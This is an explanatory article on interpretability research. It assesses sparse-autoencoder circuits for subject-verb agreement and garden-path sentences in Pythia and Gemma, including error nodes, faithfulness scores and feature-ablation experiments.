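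In the earlier worked example, the error changes by (0, 0.6) between the two sentences, and the margin has a gradient of 1.0 along the second coordinate. The next layer's residual stream receives the same change. If the next SAE also lacks a feature for this coordinate, the change ends up in its error, and the error-to-error edge has a weight of 0.6. If the next SAE has a feature that captures the whole change, the edge runs from the error to that feature and has the same weight.

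| Edge between neighbouring residual SAEs | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Feature to error | The later SAE does not fully reproduce this feature |
| Error to error | Both SAEs miss some of the same content |
| Error to feature | The later SAE has a feature for something that the earlier one missed |

In all three cases, the edge describes how two SAEs divide up the same vector. This helps explain why, as *What is the functional role of SAE errors* points out, the early error nodes at the last token in Gemma's circuit connect mostly to one another. We would expect such a chain if the residual stream carries the same unread content from layer to layer. The layers may also add to this content, but the evidence for that would be edges from attention and MLP nodes into the residual errors.

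Edges from attention nodes to residual errors are more informative. Such an edge means that attention has brought something to the token that affects the verb and that the SAE doesn't represent. The edge also shows how strongly this content affects the margin, but not what the content is. An edge out of the error identifies a later node that uses the content, but it doesn't identify the content either.

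### Do relative clauses and prepositional phrases share a mechanism?

Marks and colleagues also drew circuits for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars". In both models, these circuits share over 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits. Many features detect both prepositions and relative clauses. The overlap with the two simpler structures is smaller.

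The comparison is cleaner for Pythia, where both circuits use the same thresholds. For Gemma, the node threshold was 0.073 for relative clauses and 0.5 for prepositional phrases. The prepositional circuit has only one node before layer 13, while the relative-clause circuit has noun-number detectors from layer 0 onwards. This difference could come from the thresholds alone.

Unequal thresholds also make the percentage hard to interpret. If one circuit had 40 features and the other 200, they could share at most 40, which is all of the smaller circuit but only a fifth of the larger one. Marks and colleagues don't say which circuit the 85% refers to.

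The percentage also covers only features. Both circuits may have an error node at the same site, but the two errors could differ in content. Researchers could test this by moving an error from a prepositional sentence into a relative-clause sentence and checking whether it has the same effect on the verb.

Yao and colleagues found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism. They searched for it using sentences with prepositional phrases, and the table shows how necessary and sufficient it is on those and on other sentences.

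| Structure | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, subject missing | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, object missing | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit works about as well on relative clauses as on the sentences used to find it. Ten of its neurons are at the subject, where they mostly respond to plurals, and eight are at the last token, where some promote the correct verb and others oppose it. The circuit has no neurons at "near" or "that", so the mechanism this model shares across both kinds of sentence doesn't include boundary detectors.

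Boundary detectors may still matter, because the rest of the model keeps running during both tests, including whatever makes the head attend to the right noun. Yao and colleagues found that neurons at the preposition carry some of the signal, and they don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism.

### Does the account hold for every sentence?

A small circuit probably doesn't explain agreement in general, given that a Gemma circuit of about 1,000 nodes worked on roughly half of the sentences and failed almost completely on the rest. The Pythia-1B circuit kept working after most changes to the sentences, including new subjects and verbs, but failed when Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The circuit still works on "The guard that the doctor liked", which ends in a verb, so it doesn't need the last word to be a noun.

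A circuit can miss what matters on many inputs even when the task is very simple. In one small experiment, Gemma had to give the first letter of words that start with "E", after a few examples such as "Mirth has the first letter: M". The metric was the logit for "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. The experiment used a single SAE, on the residual stream after layer 5, and each feature's attribution score was its activation times its gradient.

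Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two features scored about ten times as high as any other, so a very sparse circuit would keep just those two. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a different feature scored highest.

The replacements were rarely similar to the main features. The replacement had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with either main feature in only 6% of these cases, whereas nearly a quarter of the SAE's features in general pass that threshold. The replacements may be backups that take over when the main features are inactive.

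The experiment identified failures from the scores alone, without ablating the other features to see whether the model would then give the wrong letter. It also covered only one letter and one layer. Still, the missing parts were all ordinary features, so SAEs with smaller errors would not necessarily solve the problem.

The annotated agreement circuits could have the same weakness because their scores are also averages. Suppose a feature has an effect of 1.0 on 5% of the sentences and none on the others. Its average effect is 0.05, so the threshold of 0.1 used for Pythia excludes it, even though it may determine the verb form in those sentences.

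### Circuits for garden-path sentences

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller also drew conclusions from circuits with poor faithfulness, but they tested the labels directly. They studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" expect a comma next, with "the bill" as the object of "signed". But the next word could also be "was", which makes "the bill" the subject of a new clause. The circuits explain the model's preference between two such continuations.

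| Example | Model | Features | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | Pythia-70M | 65 | 3.48 |
| After the politician signed the bill | Gemma-2-2B | 182 | 0.23 |
| The guitarist knew the song | Pythia-70M | 155 | 0.20 |
| The guitarist knew the song | Gemma-2-2B | 179 | 0.07 |

Hanna and Mueller accept that they haven't found the full mechanism. A faithfulness score near 1 would take many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand. They think the score of 3.48 probably means the circuit lacks important features that favour the first interpretation.

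Averaging the ratios of individual sentences may also have inflated this score, because there are only 24 sentences of each type. If 23 of them scored 1, a single sentence with a score of about 60 would raise the average to 3.48.

Their defence is that they didn't need the full mechanism. They wanted to know whether the models use syntactic features and whether they represent both interpretations at once, and for this they consider the most influential features sufficient. To check the labels, they changed groups of features while the model was running. For "After the politician signed the bill", they made three changes in Pythia:

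- At "bill", they set the features for subjects to 2.0 and those for objects to 0.
- At "signed", they set the features for the end of a clause to 2.0.
- At "bill", they set these end-of-clause features to 0.

If the labels are right, the model should now treat "the bill" as a subject and prefer "was". It did, and the opposite changes reversed its preference on sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results were the same on about 15,900 sentences from a larger dataset, although the features were identified using just a few dozen.

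The results for Gemma were more mixed. For "After the politician signed the bill", the preference reversed as predicted. For the other type, the probability of the favoured continuation rose from 0.000005 to only 0.004. It overtook "was", whose probability fell to one in a billion, but Hanna and Mueller think other words probably became more likely than either, which suggests that the edit disrupted the model's predictions more broadly.

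These experiments are good evidence that the features push the model in the direction their labels suggest. The experiments don't show that the labelled features are enough on their own, because the rest of the model was still running. Hanna and Mueller also didn't test the edges, and they note that an edge could stand for an AND, an OR, a NOT or something more complicated.

### Is a small circuit still worth having?

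The best argument for small circuits is that they narrow hundreds of thousands of features down to a list short enough for people to read and test. A hypothesis based on such a list can be correct even if the circuit's faithfulness is 0.07.

Marks and colleagues applied this to a different task. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier mostly learned gender. They examined the 67 features in its circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero.

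| Pythia classifier, on balanced data | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% |
| 55 irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% |

The last row also gives evidence about the errors, because Marks and colleagues removed only features. If the SAE errors had still contained gender in an easily usable form, the retrained classifier could have learned to rely on it again. Its accuracy for gender stayed close to chance, so the readable features seem to have contained most of the usable gender information. Agreement across a relative clause is different, because averaging out the residual errors removes most of the margin.

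Critics can object that the labels explain only the part of the circuit that people can interpret. Researchers label the features because they can, and then label the error nodes based on the features around them. The explanation would sound just as convincing if the errors carried most of the effect at some step. Someone could understand all 69 features in the Pythia circuit perfectly and still not know how the model keeps track of the subject across the clause.

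A readable circuit may not describe the original model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* presents evidence that, in models trained to have mostly zero weights, pruning can produce circuits that were not really there. It cites earlier work in which similar methods got good results on vision tasks from networks with random weights.

This second objection is weaker for the agreement circuits, because Marks and colleagues scored nodes by their estimated effects in the intact model and didn't train a mask to produce the right answer. It applies more strongly to the trained masks that Caples and colleagues used.

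Defenders can answer the first objection with the restoration experiment in Gemma, where resetting about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 repaired most of the damage from ablating the errors. Much of the errors' effect may therefore eventually pass through readable features. But the experiment sets those features directly, so it doesn't explain how the errors help produce their values.

Small circuits therefore seem useful for choosing which features to test in experiments, but weak as explanations of how the model gets from subject to verb. It would help if researchers published each annotated circuit with a second faithfulness score, measured after replacing its error nodes with their averages. If the 69 Pythia features scored 0.20 on this measure, the labels would cover nearly everything the circuit does, whereas a score of 0.05 would mean that about three quarters of the circuit's margin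 depends on nodes nobody can interpret.
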